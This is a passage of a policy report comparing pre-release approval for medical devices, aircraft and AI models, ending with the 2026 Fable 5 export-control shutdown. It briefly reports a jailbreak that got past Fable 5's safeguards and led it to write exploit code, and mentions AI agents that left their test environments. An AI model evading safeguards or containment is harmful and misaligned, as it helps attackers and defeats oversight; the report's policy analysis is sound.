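The FDA asked the Institute of Medicine, an independent body that advises the American government on health, to review the 510(k) system. The institute's report, *Medical Devices and the Public's Health* (2011), concluded that clearance generally does not evaluate whether a device is safe and effective. Clearance establishes that a device is similar to a predicate, and most of the original predicates had never been evaluated that way. The institute did not conclude that the devices in use were dangerous. It thought the legal standard could not provide the assurance of safety and effectiveness that people expected, and it advised the FDA to replace the 510(k) route instead of spending more on repairing it.

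American courts take a similar view of what clearance proves. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Supreme Court noted that the FDA spent about 1,200 hours reviewing an application for premarket approval (PMA) and 20 on a 510(k) submission for clearance. It allowed an injured patient to sue the maker of a cleared pacemaker part over its design. In 2008 the court blocked most such suits over devices with a PMA, because the FDA had examined their safety directly. FDA regulations forbid a company to advertise clearance as official approval.

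Studies of recalls give the critics some support. In *Medical Device Recalls and the FDA Approval Process* (2011), Diana Zuckerman, Paul Brown and Steven Nissen examined the 113 recalls from 2005 to 2009 that the FDA considered most serious because the device could cause grave injury or death. They reported that 80 of the devices (71 per cent) had come through 510(k) and 21 (19 per cent) through PMA. They argued that the FDA was letting devices with life-threatening faults avoid a proper review.

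But far more than 71 per cent of reviewed devices come through 510(k), so a cleared device was less likely to end in a serious recall than one with a PMA. Ralph Hall, a law professor at the University of Minnesota whose work the industry often cited, found that over 99.5 per cent of 510(k) submissions led to no serious recall, and that many recalls came from manufacturing and other faults that a trial before sale would not have revealed. His figure is reassuring about sudden failures but less so about implants like the ASR, because their faults take years to appear and somebody has to notice them before there can be a recall.

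Kushal Kadakia, Sanket Dhruva and colleagues reported in JAMA in 2023 that cleared devices whose predicates had a recall of the most serious class were about six times as likely to have such a recall as devices whose predicates had not. Part of this may reflect the type of product, since an infusion pump is usually compared with another infusion pump and all pumps can fail dangerously. Still, the result gives the FDA a good reason to examine more closely any application that relies on a recalled device.

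The FDA declined to abolish the 510(k) route, though it said it was open to improvements. AdvaMed, the trade association for device makers, rejected the 2011 report more sharply, saying that cleared devices had a very good safety record and that a wholly new system would delay useful products. Many of these products are small improvements on familiar tools, and doctors would learn little from a new trial of them. In 2018 the FDA conceded part of the critics' case, saying that nearly a fifth of 510(k)s relied on predicates more than ten years old and that it wanted companies to use newer ones. It has since issued draft advice on choosing predicates but has kept the basic test.

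Funding also limits how thorough the reviews can be. In fiscal year 2025, the standard fee was about $24,000 for a 510(k) and about $541,000 for a PMA. In *FDA Public Meeting on MDUFA VI*, Zuckerman told the agency that the smaller fee cannot pay for a review that is both thorough and quick.

### How software became a device

The Act defines a device by the use its maker intends, so an article meant to diagnose, treat or prevent disease can be a device even if it never touches a patient. Between 1985 and 1987 the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine with faulty software, gave six patients massive overdoses, and at least three died. In 1987 the FDA published a draft policy that applied the device rules to medical software, including programs sold on their own.

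Phones and hospital computers later filled with programs that had some connection with health, and in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 Congress removed several kinds from the definition:

- software for hospital administration, such as billing and scheduling;
- software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and has nothing to do with treating disease;
- electronic patient records, under certain conditions;
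- software that only stores, transfers or displays test results;
- some software that advises doctors, if it does not analyse medical images or signals and the doctor can independently review the basis for its advice.

The last exclusion matters most for AI. A program that recommends a drug from a patient's records may be exempt from review if it shows a doctor its reasons. Programs that read scans or advise patients directly about treatment are not exempt. In January 2026 the FDA loosened its reading of the rule. National Law Review reported that the agency will not enforce the device requirements against software that recommends a single option, such as one particular antibiotic, if the software meets the other conditions. Under a companion policy, fitness apps and activity trackers stay outside the rules as long as their makers do not claim that the products diagnose or treat a disease,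 according to Mondaq's *FDA Relaxes Restrictions Over Wearables and AI Decision-Making Tools*.

### AI on the FDA's list

The FDA has no separate approval process for AI. It classifies an AI program like any other device, and the maker can ask it to approve some future changes in advance. IntuitionLabs' *FDA AI-Enabled Medical Device Authorization Pathways* (2026) counted 1,614 entries on the agency's public list of AI-enabled devices on 5 September 2026. Of these, 1,553 (96.2 per cent) came through 510(k), 40 through De Novo and 21 through PMA. About three-quarters were for radiology. According to the FDA's page *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, the agency finds devices for the list mainly by searching their public summaries for AI terms, so the real total may be higher.

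IDx-DR, which the FDA authorized through De Novo in April 2018, is an example of a device with a strong application. The program examines photographs of the retina for damage caused by diabetes and gives a result without a doctor reading the image. Its maker tested it on 900 patients at ten primary care sites. It detected about 87 per cent of the patients who had more than mild disease and correctly gave a negative result for about 90 per cent of those who did not. Makers of later eye-screening programs could then use it as a predicate.

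Many other AI devices have less evidence behind them. RAPS (2025) described a study of 903 devices authorized up to August 2024. Only slightly more than half had a public summary that reported a clinical performance study, and almost a quarter of the summaries stated that no performance study had been done. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched trial registers and journals and linked only 34 devices to a registered prospective trial. He found only three that had been tested for effects such as deaths, illness or return to hospital. His search would miss data that companies gave the FDA but never published. Accuracy may be a fair test for a program that measures a heart chamber, but an accurate program can still fail to help patients if doctors ignore it or if it finds disease that would never have caused harm.

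Predicate chains also link AI devices to older technology. Urs Muehlematter, Christian Bluethgen and Kerstin Vokinger mapped the predicates of cleared AI devices in 2023 and found that more than a third descended directly from a device without AI. Comparing a new device with such a predicate can show that two programs do the same job, but it reveals little about errors peculiar to machine learning, such as poor results on patients unlike those in the training data, unless the FDA separately asks for tests of them.

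### Devices built on large language models

A health department spokesperson told the trade publication MedTech Dive that, by September 2026, the FDA had not authorized any device that uses generative AI (AI that writes text or makes images), including the large language models behind chatbots. Some companies avoid FDA review by selling administrative tools. The agency also does not regulate general chatbots, although many people ask them about their health.

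On 18 August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on how it might review medical devices that use generative AI. The law firm Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains that the FDA's scheme ranks risk by combining how independently a device acts with how badly a wrong output could hurt someone. A program that drafts a note for a doctor would rank far below one that changes a prescription by itself.

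The paper also suggests a new kind of test. Reviewers normally check software on a representative sample of inputs and outputs, but for generative AI "the range of possible inputs and outputs may be too large", according to RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (2026). The FDA therefore modelled the new test on how doctors qualify. A device would first undergo standard benchmark tests, and its maker would then confirm its performance in clinical use. The agency is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards.

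Many device makers will build on a model that another company trained. The FDA proposes letting the model's developer choose to send the agency a confidential file, which reviewers would consult when a device maker applies. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) notes that such a file would not authorize the model for any use, and the device maker would still have to prove its own product safe and effective.

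None of this is policy yet. The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* leaves open even whether the agency has the legal power to do what it discusses. The FDA had received more than 500 comments by November, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supported the two-part risk ranking but asked the FDA to refine it and to leave alone any software that does not meet the legal definition of a device.

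A few patients can already use unauthorized products. Under the FDA's *TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot*, selected companies may offer digital devices within one Medicare payment programme, and the agency may agree not to enforce the requirement for clearance or an IDE. Companies can also ask to be excused from the rules on consent and ethics review. The devices must not pose a potential for serious risk, and the companies must collect data on how patients fare and are expected to apply for authorization later. Becker's Behavioral Health's *4 companies sign on to FDA's digital device pilot* lists the first participants, two of which use generative AI. One of them, Limbic, offers Medicare patients with significant depression or anxiety a course of therapy from an AI voice agent. Clearance usually comes before a product is used in care, but in this pilot the evidence for clearance will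 come from patients who are already using the product as part of their care.

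## How does an aircraft fly before its design is certified?

American aviation law prohibits flying an uncertified aircraft but not selling one. Nobody may operate a civil aircraft without an airworthiness certificate, which the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issues for each aircraft. Boeing has therefore been able to take orders for the 777X, its newest large airliner, since 2013. Airlines have ordered more than 500, although the FAA has not yet certified the design. Airlines won't accept aircraft they cannot fly, so the rule prevents delivery almost as effectively as a ban on sales would. The main difference is that an aircraft maker can seek orders for years before approval, while a drug maker may not promote a drug that is still in trials.

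### Certificates for the design, the factory and the aircraft

Before an airliner can carry passengers, the FAA makes three separate decisions. It issues a type certificate when it finds that the design meets the safety rules. A production certificate allows a factory to build copies of that design under an approved quality system. The FAA then issues an airworthiness certificate when it finds that a particular aircraft matches the design and is in condition to fly safely.

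A well-designed aircraft can still be unsafe if it is built badly. In January 2024 a panel blew out of the side of a nearly new Boeing 737 in flight because factory workers had not refitted the four bolts that should have held it. The design called for the bolts, so the FAA responded by limiting how many 737s Boeing could build each month until its quality control improved. For drugs, a single new drug application covers both the product and how the company makes it.

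An experimental certificate lets an aircraft fly before its design is certified. Airworthiness certificates are either standard or special, as Lancair Owners' *Blazing a New Trail in a "Special" Place* explains, and the experimental certificate is a special one. An airliner in service has a standard certificate, which depends on a type certificate.

### From application to type certificate

Joby Aviation's air taxi shows how certification works for an unusual design. The Californian company's electric aircraft carries a pilot and four passengers. It takes off vertically on six propellers, which then tilt forward so that it can fly with its wing providing the lift.

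Joby applied for a type certificate in 2018. The FAA and the applicant first settle the certification basis, the list of rules the design must meet. For an ordinary airliner, this is mostly the published rules in force on the date of application, and the FAA adds special conditions for features those rules do not cover. No existing set of rules fitted Joby's aircraft. The FAA first planned to treat it as a small aeroplane, dropped that plan in 2022, and published the final criteria in March 2024.

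For each rule, the company and the FAA then agree on a means of compliance, the kind of proof the company will offer. This may be a calculation, a laboratory test, a flight test or an inspection. The company writes the agreed means into certification plans and more detailed test plans. Joby said in a statement, which TipRanks quoted, that it had spent more than a decade working with the FAA on the rules, the means of compliance and the plans.

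Ground tests come next. The wing of a large aircraft must carry one and a half times the greatest load that engineers expect in service, and hold it for three seconds. When Boeing ran this test on a 777X in 2019, the fuselage split open at about 99 per cent of the required load. The maker of an airliner must also show that everyone on a full aircraft can get out within 90 seconds with half the exits blocked.

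The company's pilots fly the aircraft first. They start with gentle manoeuvres and work towards the limits of speed and height, and the company gives the results to the FAA. If the FAA thinks the design is mature enough, it issues a Type Inspection Authorization, which allows FAA pilots to begin the official test flights. These flights require aircraft that match the final design. According to Joby Aviation's *Joby Begins Power-On Testing of First Conforming Aircraft* (2025), the company began ground tests on the first of several such aircraft in November 2025.

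The authorization is a second approval within the testing programme. In 2021 the FAA refused to grant it for Boeing's 777X, partly because the nose of a test aircraft had pitched without a command from the pilots. Boeing could keep flying the aircraft for research, but those flights did not count towards the certificate. The FAA allowed the first certification test flights in July 2024 and has approved the rest in stages.

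The FAA issues the type certificate once it has accepted the company's proof that the design complies with every item on the list. For an aircraft with a new type of jet engine, the proof includes at least 300 hours of flying to check that everything works reliably. The engine also needs its own type certificate.

### How long it takes and what it costs

Neither the 777-9, the first version of the 777X, nor Joby's air taxi had a type certificate by November 2026.

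| | Boeing 777-9 | Joby air taxi |
|---|---|---|
| Formal start | Launch in 2013 | Application in 2018 |
| First flight of a full-size aircraft | January 2020 | 2017 |
| Official FAA test flights | Began in July 2024, still incomplete | Due after further steps in the first half of 2027 |
| First paying passengers in the United States | 2027 at the earliest | 2027 at the earliest |
| Money | About $15 billion in accounting losses by October 2025 | About $1.9 billion for research and development, 2021 to 2025 |

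Boeing had hoped to deliver the 777-9 in 2020. In September 2026 Dexter (2026), in *Boeing 777-9 впервые поднялся в воздух ещё в 2020 году*, reported that testing would run into 2027, and the German trade site airliners.de, in *Boeing meldet neue Verzögerungen bei der 777X*, attributed the delay to the engines still awaiting approval. On 27 October Boeing's chief executive said the company still lacked FAA authorization to complete the certification flights, according to *波音首席执行官表示：仍未获得美国联邦航空管理局（FAA）授权完成777X飞行测试认证* (2026) on the Chinese financial site 东方财富网. Aviation Week expected another delay in November in *Where Is The Boeing 777X?*.

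Joby's schedule has slipped too. When it reported its 2025 results, the company still planned early American operations for 2026 (Joby Aviation, *Joby Reports Fourth Quarter 2025 Financial Results*, 2026). By November it was aiming for 2027 and had given no date for its type certificate (Ryan, *Joby, Archer Push Initial Passenger Operations to 2027*, 2026).

It is hard to say how much of the time and money is due to the approval requirement. The spending in Joby's accounts, which edgar.tools tabulates, includes the cost of designing the aircraft, and Boeing's losses include the cost of being late. The original 777 was certified in April 1995, ten months after its first flight, so even a strict regime does not have to take seven years. The FAA has become more cautious since then, but the 777X has also had engine and structural problems that a sensible company would have had to fix under any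 rules.

Regulators elsewhere have moved faster on air taxis. In October 2023 China certified EHang's EH216-S, a pilotless two-seater, less than three years after EHang applied. It is a simpler aircraft than Joby's, with a range of about 30 kilometres (19 miles), compared with the 150 miles Joby advertises.

### Flying on an experimental certificate

Joby has flown full-size aircraft since 2017 without a type certificate, because the law lets the FAA issue experimental certificates. The Code of Federal Regulations (2013) requires a company applying for one to tell the FAA the purpose of the experiment, how much time or how many flights it expects to need, and the areas it will fly over. A certificate for research or test flying lasts for a limited period, after which the company has to renew it.

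The current list of purposes appears in eCFR's *Issue of experimental airworthiness certificates*, part of the government's online edition of its regulations. A company developing an aircraft would mainly use four of them:

- research and development, such as testing a new design or a new piece of equipment;
- flights to show that the aircraft complies with the safety rules;
- training the company's own crews;
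- market surveys, which include sales demonstrations and training for customers' crews.

The list also includes air races, air shows and aircraft that amateurs build for their own education or recreation. About 30,000 home-built aircraft fly in the United States on this basis and will never need a type certificate. The legal category is therefore wider than research and covers several kinds of flying without paying passengers.

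Section 91.319 of the federal aviation rules sets the operating limits for experimental aircraft. The pilot may use the aircraft only for the purpose on its certificate. The pilot must stay inside an area the FAA assigns until tests have shown that the aircraft is controllable at all its normal speeds and has no hazardous features, as Pilotfriend's *Aircraft having experimental certificates* sets out. Without special permission, the pilot may not fly over densely populated areas or on busy air routes, and anyone on board must know that the aircraft is experimental. For research flights, the FAA usually allows only people essential to the flight on board.

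The rule on paid flying in experimental aircraft has become more detailed. The older text that Pilotfriend reproduces banned carrying any person or cargo for hire. The newer text, in Angle of Attack's *Aircraft Having Experimental Certificates*, lists the kinds of paid operation it forbids, including those that need an airline or charter certificate. It allows some paid flying, such as certain kinds of pilot training, but a company still cannot run an air taxi service with an experimental aircraft.

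The research permission is safe enough because it limits where the aircraft flies, who is on board and what anyone pays. Limiting where it flies matters most for people on the ground, who have not agreed to take part in a test. In February 2022 one of Joby's prototypes lost a propeller blade during a high-speed test and crashed in a remote part of California. A pilot on the ground was flying it, and nobody was hurt. The limits protect test crews less. In 2011 a Gulfstream G650 business jet crashed during a take-off test in New Mexico, killing the two pilots and two engineers on board. As professionals, they understood the risk much better than a passenger could.

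Because test aircraft can't carry paying passengers, manufacturers have little reason to keep them in testing longer than necessary. Drug trials need a similar ban on profit, but they can't exclude the public because the evidence comes from patients. Test flights can produce nearly all their evidence with a trained crew and ballast in place of passengers.

A market survey certificate lets a company demonstrate its aircraft to potential customers. The company must normally have flown the aircraft for at least 50 hours first. Archer Aviation, a rival of Joby, received one in November 2026 for its Midnight aircraft, and Ryan reports that it allows piloted demonstration flights in Los Angeles, for now only from ordinary runways. Archer's chief executive plans to be the aircraft's first passenger in 2027, with other passenger flights to follow under the same kind of certificate. Archer can ask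 for permission to demonstrate vertical flight only after a pilot has completed the change from hovering to flying on the wing.

Some exceptions also allow limited operation between testing and full service. The FAA can issue a provisional certificate for a design that is nearly finished. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2010), the operator may then carry only people who have a proper interest in the flights or whom both the manufacturer and the FAA have specifically authorized. A federal pilot programme for electric air taxis goes further and could allow limited commercial flights before type certification. Joby says its commercial flights under the programme will depend on substantial official flight testing. The programme resembles the FDA's pilot programme for digital health devices, except that pilots from the FAA will have flown much of the test programme before the public boards.

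### One failure in a billion hours

For large aircraft, the FAA requires any failure that would prevent safe flight and landing to be "extremely improbable", and it does not allow a single fault to cause one. By convention, extremely improbable means no more than about one occurrence in a billion flight hours. The limit applies separately to each type of catastrophic failure, such as the loss of all flight controls. Limits are looser for small aircraft, and the FAA's guidance accepts about one in a million flight hours for a simple aeroplane with one piston engine.

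The figure comes from a rough calculation that regulators made decades ago. Airliners then had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and faults in their systems caused roughly a tenth of these, or one in ten million hours. The regulators assumed that a large aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic failures and divided the risk equally among them:

10⁻⁶ × 1/10 × 1/100 = 10⁻⁹

No company could demonstrate such a rate by flying. To be 95 per cent confident that a failure happens less than once in a billion hours, testers would need to fly about three billion hours without seeing it. Five test aircraft, each flying 1,000 hours a year, would need 600,000 years to do that.

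Engineers therefore estimate the risk from the design. They list everything the aircraft has to do, work out what would happen if each function failed, and trace the combinations of faults that could cause the worst outcomes. Suppose a flight computer fails once in 100,000 hours and a second computer can take over. If the two fail independently, the chance of losing both in the same hour is 10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵, or one in ten billion, which meets the standard. Engineers get the failure rates of the parts from bench tests and service records, and use test flights to check that the aircraft behaves as the analysis predicts.

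The weak point is the assumption that systems fail independently. The DC-10 airliner had three hydraulic systems to move its control surfaces, and its maker and the FAA considered the loss of all three so unlikely that pilots had no procedure for it. In 1989 the tail engine of a United Airlines DC-10 broke apart over Iowa. The fragments disabled all three systems, and more than 100 people died. Each system was reliable enough by itself, but all three ran close together through the tail.

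Software needs a different argument because it does not wear out. A program fails when particular circumstances expose a mistake its designers made, so engineers have no failure rate to look up. The FAA accepts an industry standard, DO-178C, that grades software by the harm its failure could do and requires more care for higher grades. At the top grade the developer must meet 71 objectives, including tracing the code back to written requirements and testing that each condition in a decision can change the result by itself. Meeting them gives good reason to trust a program, but it does not measure how often the program will fail. In 1993 two NASA researchers, Ricky Butler and George Finelli, showed that testing could not establish such low failure rates for software in any practical amount of time.

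### Why manufacturers check their own designs

The FAA does not have enough staff to examine all this evidence. Federal law lets it appoint private individuals and companies to do much of the work. At a large manufacturer, a unit of the company's own employees approves test plans, witnesses tests and signs findings on the agency's behalf. In 2004 the Government Accountability Office reported that these delegates did more than 90 per cent of the FAA's certification work. In 2019 the head of the agency told the Senate that the FAA would need about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion to do all the work itself.

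Apart from saving money, one argument for delegation is that the people who know most about a new flight-control system usually work for the company that designed it. If FAA engineers had to repeat every calculation, they would have less time for the parts of a design that are new or dangerous. Without delegation, the agency might also take longer to approve small safety improvements, and airlines would fly without them in the meantime.

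The manufacturer's employees who sign approvals for the FAA depend on the company for their salaries and promotions, and a company that is behind schedule wants their signatures quickly. Congress tightened the system in 2020, after two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX killed 346 people and investigators found that the FAA had delegated much of the review of the plane's flight-control software to Boeing. The FAA must now approve each of these employees individually, and the law penalizes managers who interfere with their work. In 2024 an expert panel found that Boeing's structure still left room for retaliation against these employees.

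The FAA can also take delegated powers back. It stopped Boeing from issuing airworthiness certificates for new 737 MAX aircraft in 2019 and for new 787s in 2022, and sent its own inspectors to do the job. It began sharing the work with Boeing again in September 2025 and restored Boeing's full authority in July 2026, after an eight-month review (Walsh, 2026, *FAA Allows Boeing To Resume New Aircraft Certifications*). The FAA could take over this work fairly easily because it involved inspecting finished aircraft against a known design. Taking over the analysis of a new design would probably be much harder, because the FAA would first need engineers who understood that design as well as the company's engineers do.

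### Why a wing is easier to approve than a drug

Aviation can rely so heavily on analysis because engineers understand the physics. They can calculate how far a wing will bend under a given load, check the calculation at some loads on a test rig, and trust it for the loads in between. In a 2006 test, the wing of the Airbus A380 broke at 1.45 times the greatest expected load, about 3 per cent short of the required 1.5. Airbus strengthened the wing slightly and satisfied European regulators by calculation, without breaking a second wing.

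Drug makers can't predict test results nearly as well as aircraft makers can. Most drugs that enter phase 2 trials never reach phase 3, although all of them looked promising in the laboratory. An aircraft maker can redesign a part that fails and test it again, but a drug maker usually can't repair a failed drug, because changing the molecule creates a new drug that needs new trials. The main risk for a large aircraft manufacturer is therefore that certification will be delayed, while for a drug company it is that the drug will fail completely.

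Engineers can still be wrong about a new technology. The de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner, entered service in 1952 with British approval. Two of the aircraft broke up in the air in 1954, killing 56 people, because repeated changes in cabin pressure had cracked the metal. De Havilland had tested a section of the cabin for this kind of fatigue and found that it lasted well. But the company had earlier tested the same section at very high pressure, which happened to make the metal more resistant to cracking. Many of today's detailed rules, including those on metal fatigue, grew out of accidents like these.

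*Certified Safe* (2024) proposes a version of type certification for frontier AI models. While a model was in training, the regulator would list the requirements for release and the developer would plan experiments to prove that the model met each one. It calls the FAA's record "remarkably successful", citing only two deaths in American commercial aviation since 2010. That figure overstates the success of certification, because it leaves out people who died in American-certified aircraft abroad, including those on the 737 MAX, and because pilots, mechanics and air traffic controllers deserve much of the credit. It is also out of date, since a collision between an airliner and an army helicopter over Washington killed 67 people in January 2025.

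*Certified Safe* also departs from aviation practice by proposing that developers get permission before training a very large model. An aircraft company needs no such permission to design or build a prototype. The FAA's control begins when the company wants to fly it, which is reasonable because a parked aircraft endangers almost nobody outside the building. *Certified Safe* proposes earlier control for AI, partly because of the risk of theft that Carpenter and Ezell raised, and partly because a developer could use a model internally without approval.

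## Which AI rules already separate research from release?

China, the European Union and the United States all leave AI research largely free, but only China routinely requires companies to get an authority's agreement before offering a model to the public. European law distinguishes research from release in more detail, but companies usually don't need permission to release a model. The United States has no comparable statute, but its government forced one model off the market in June 2026 and delayed another.

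### China's filing system

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services took effect on 15 August 2023. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, issued them with six other agencies. They govern anyone who uses generative AI to offer text, images, audio or video to the public in mainland China. Article 2 exempts companies, universities and research bodies that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public there. A draft from April 2023 had no such exemption.

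The exemption is broader than the research permissions for drugs and aircraft because it covers use as well as research. A Chinese bank can run a model for its own staff without filing anything under the Measures, and a developer can use an unreleased model to work on its own software. An American drug maker can't give an experimental compound to its own employees without an IND.

Article 17 requires a security assessment and a filing for any public service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. Officials read this broadly enough to include most public chatbots. In practice a company goes through four steps:

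1. It tests its own service, or hires a testing firm, and writes a security assessment.
2. It sends the assessment to the CAC's provincial office, along with an account of its training data, its user agreement, its list of blocked keywords and its test questions.
3. The provincial office examines the file, tries out the service and often asks for changes. It then passes the application to the CAC in Beijing.
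4. The CAC carries out its own review. If it is satisfied, it gives the service a filing number and adds it to a public list.

A technical document of February 2024, which a national standard has since built on, lists 31 risks for companies to test and sets pass marks. Testers draw at least 1,000 questions from a bank of at least 2,000, and at least 90 per cent of the answers must be acceptable. The service must also refuse at least 95 per cent of the questions it ought to refuse. It may refuse no more than 5 per cent of a separate set that it ought to answer, so a company cannot pass with a chatbot that refuses nearly everything.

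The CAC had accepted 302 services by the end of 2024 and more than 700 by the end of 2025. Companies that build on a model already on the list can use a simpler registration with the provincial office. The Measures set no deadline for the full review, and Chinese lawyers commonly tell clients to allow three to six months. Baidu, for example, presented its chatbot Ernie Bot in March 2023 and let invited users try it, but did not open it to everyone until 31 August, when the CAC accepted the first group of services.

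Chinese law calls this procedure a filing, which normally means notifying an authority rather than asking it for a licence. But a company cannot safely launch without a filing number, and the regulator rejects some applications. An employee of one AI company told the Financial Times in 2024 that its model had failed the first time, that officials did not make clear why, and that the whole process took months. The system comes close to approval regulation as Carpenter and Ezell define it, because the company has to run tests and the regulator uses the results to decide on release.

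Most of China's pre-launch tests concern what a model says. The list of risks begins with content that threatens the state or socialist values, followed by discrimination, commercial wrongdoing and violations of personal rights. Much less of it concerns whether a model could help someone break into a computer network. China's experience is good evidence that a regulator can review several hundred AI services a year before launch, but it is little evidence of whether such a review would catch the dangers that worry Hinton or the White House.

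### The European Union's exemptions

Article 2 of the EU's 2024 AI Act has two exemptions for research. Article 2(6) exempts AI systems and models developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". A university's program for predicting the shapes of proteins could qualify permanently. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development on any AI system or model, including by commercial developers, until a company places it on the market or puts it into service.

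"Putting into service" includes a company's first use of its own AI system for the intended purpose. If a hospital group builds a program that ranks emergency patients and starts using it in its own hospitals, the exemption ends even though the group has sold nothing. In China the same program would stay outside the Measures. The EU Act is more lenient about general-purpose models. Its preamble indicates that a model used only for its developer's internal processes may fall outside the rules, provided those processes are not essential to a product for others and do not affect people's rights.

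Article 2(8) does not cover testing in real-world conditions. A company that wants to try out a high-risk system on real people, such as a program that sorts job applications, can do so before it goes on the market, but only under conditions that resemble those for a drug trial:

- The company sends a test plan to the national authority. If the authority does not reply within 30 days, the company may treat the plan as approved, unless national law excludes tacit approval.
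- Participants give informed consent and can withdraw at any time. There is a narrow exception for law enforcement.
- The test lasts no more than six months, and the company can extend it once by another six.
- The company must be able to reverse or disregard the system's predictions and decisions.
- It registers the test in an EU database and reports serious incidents.

The Act combines a research permission much like the IND, including the 30-day wait, with a far weaker check before market entry. For most high-risk systems, the company checks that its own product meets the requirements, signs a declaration and attaches the CE mark, the European sign of conformity. An outside body must examine some biometric systems, as well as AI inside products that already need such an examination, including many medical devices. The high-risk rules are also due to take effect later than the rest of the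 Act, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them further.

Since August 2025, the EU AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on their models, respect copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. The Act presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Developers of such models must also test them (including by attacking them as a hostile user would), reduce the risks they find, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents.

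A developer must tell the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has crossed the threshold or will cross it, which can be well before training ends. Under a voluntary code of practice from July 2025, developers also send the Commission a safety report around the time of release, but they do not have to wait for an answer.

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. Fines reach 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers are serious, but nearly all apply after release, like a drug recall. A developer that has done its own tests and written its own documents can launch a frontier model in Europe whenever it chooses. The Act therefore lacks the pre-release veto over frontier models that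 approval regulation requires.

It is also unclear how much of a developer's work Article 2(8) protects, and lawyers have disagreed about this in connection with the Commission's inquiry into AI agents that left their test environments. The duty to manage systemic risk is hard to limit to the period after release because developers must do much of the testing beforehand.

### The American order of June 2026

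President Trump considered a stricter system in May 2026, after Anthropic's Mythos Preview alarmed officials with its skill at finding software flaws. A draft order would have required a 90-day government review before release, according to The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order*. Trump cancelled the signing on 21 May, worried that the order "could dull America's edge on AI technology". AI companies had argued that compulsory tests would put them at a disadvantage against Chinese rivals.

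On 2 June he signed a weaker version, Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. Under the order, the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, works with other agencies on a classified test of how well AI models can attack computer systems. The NSA's director decides which models score high enough to be "covered frontier models", and developers can ask for a decision while a model is still under development. The developer of a covered model may give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together. The partners are supposed to use the early access to strengthen critical infrastructure such as power and banking networks.

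The government's 30-day period comes before even a limited release, not just before public release as press accounts often suggest, so the public might wait considerably longer than 30 days. The process requires the developer's consent. Under Section 3(c), nothing in Section 3 authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing AI models. The government still keeps its powers under other laws, and the Commerce Department used one of them ten days later.

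The law firm Ropes & Gray expected the voluntary scheme to become hard for companies to refuse, because a developer that stayed out while its competitors took part would face informal pressure. It also noted that developers may not know in advance whether a model will meet a secret threshold. An aircraft maker, by contrast, settles the list of applicable rules with the FAA at the start and can design the aircraft to meet them.

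### The Claude Fable 5 shutdown

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with different safeguards, on 9 June. Fable 5 was for general use, and classifiers (smaller AI programs that monitor each conversation) blocked requests that might help someone attack a computer system. Mythos 5 had fewer restrictions and went only to a small group of organisations that defend such systems. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that before the launch it had worked with the American government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers, which together had spent thousands of hours trying to get past Fable's safeguards.

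On 12 June, Anthropic received an export-control order from the Commerce Department that barred all foreign nationals, wherever they were, from using Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5. American export law can treat giving a foreigner in the United States access to technology as an export, so the order applied even to Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality right away, so it shut both models down for everyone. According to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the order was the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

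The order did not separate research from release. Under it, Anthropic's foreign staff lost access to the new models even inside their own company, whereas a drug company's scientists can keep studying a drug in the laboratory after the FDA takes it off the market.

The dispute began when researchers at Amazon reported a "jailbreak", a way of phrasing requests that got past Fable's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the technique led Fable to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. When Anthropic gave the same tasks to other models, several less capable ones found the same flaws, and every model it tested could produce the demonstration. Anthropic has a strong interest in this result, but the government's letter of 12 June contained no technical details to check it against.

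The administration said that Amazon had raised a security concern and Anthropic had not taken it seriously, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Officials feared that hostile governments or criminals could unlock the abilities that Anthropic had held back. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that officials had also asked the company to withdraw Fable voluntarily, and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted.

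Anthropic itself had judged the model too dangerous for the public without safeguards, as the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* observed, so a weakness in those safeguards could reasonably worry officials. But Anthropic was in a bitter dispute with the administration over military uses of its models, and the Pentagon had declared it a "supply chain risk" in March. Some observers saw the order as further punishment, while others thought Anthropic had invited it by advertising how dangerous its technology was (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*).

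On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick partly lifted the controls. He let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5 again, along with Anthropic's foreign employees. He lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available worldwide again the next day.

Anthropic accepted conditions in return. Alberto, in *Fable is Back*, quotes from Lutnick's letter, which records the company's agreement to look for and deal with security risks and to work with the government on standards and releases for "Mythos, Fable, and future models". Lutnick reserved the right to require a licence again if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. For its part, Anthropic announced that it would:

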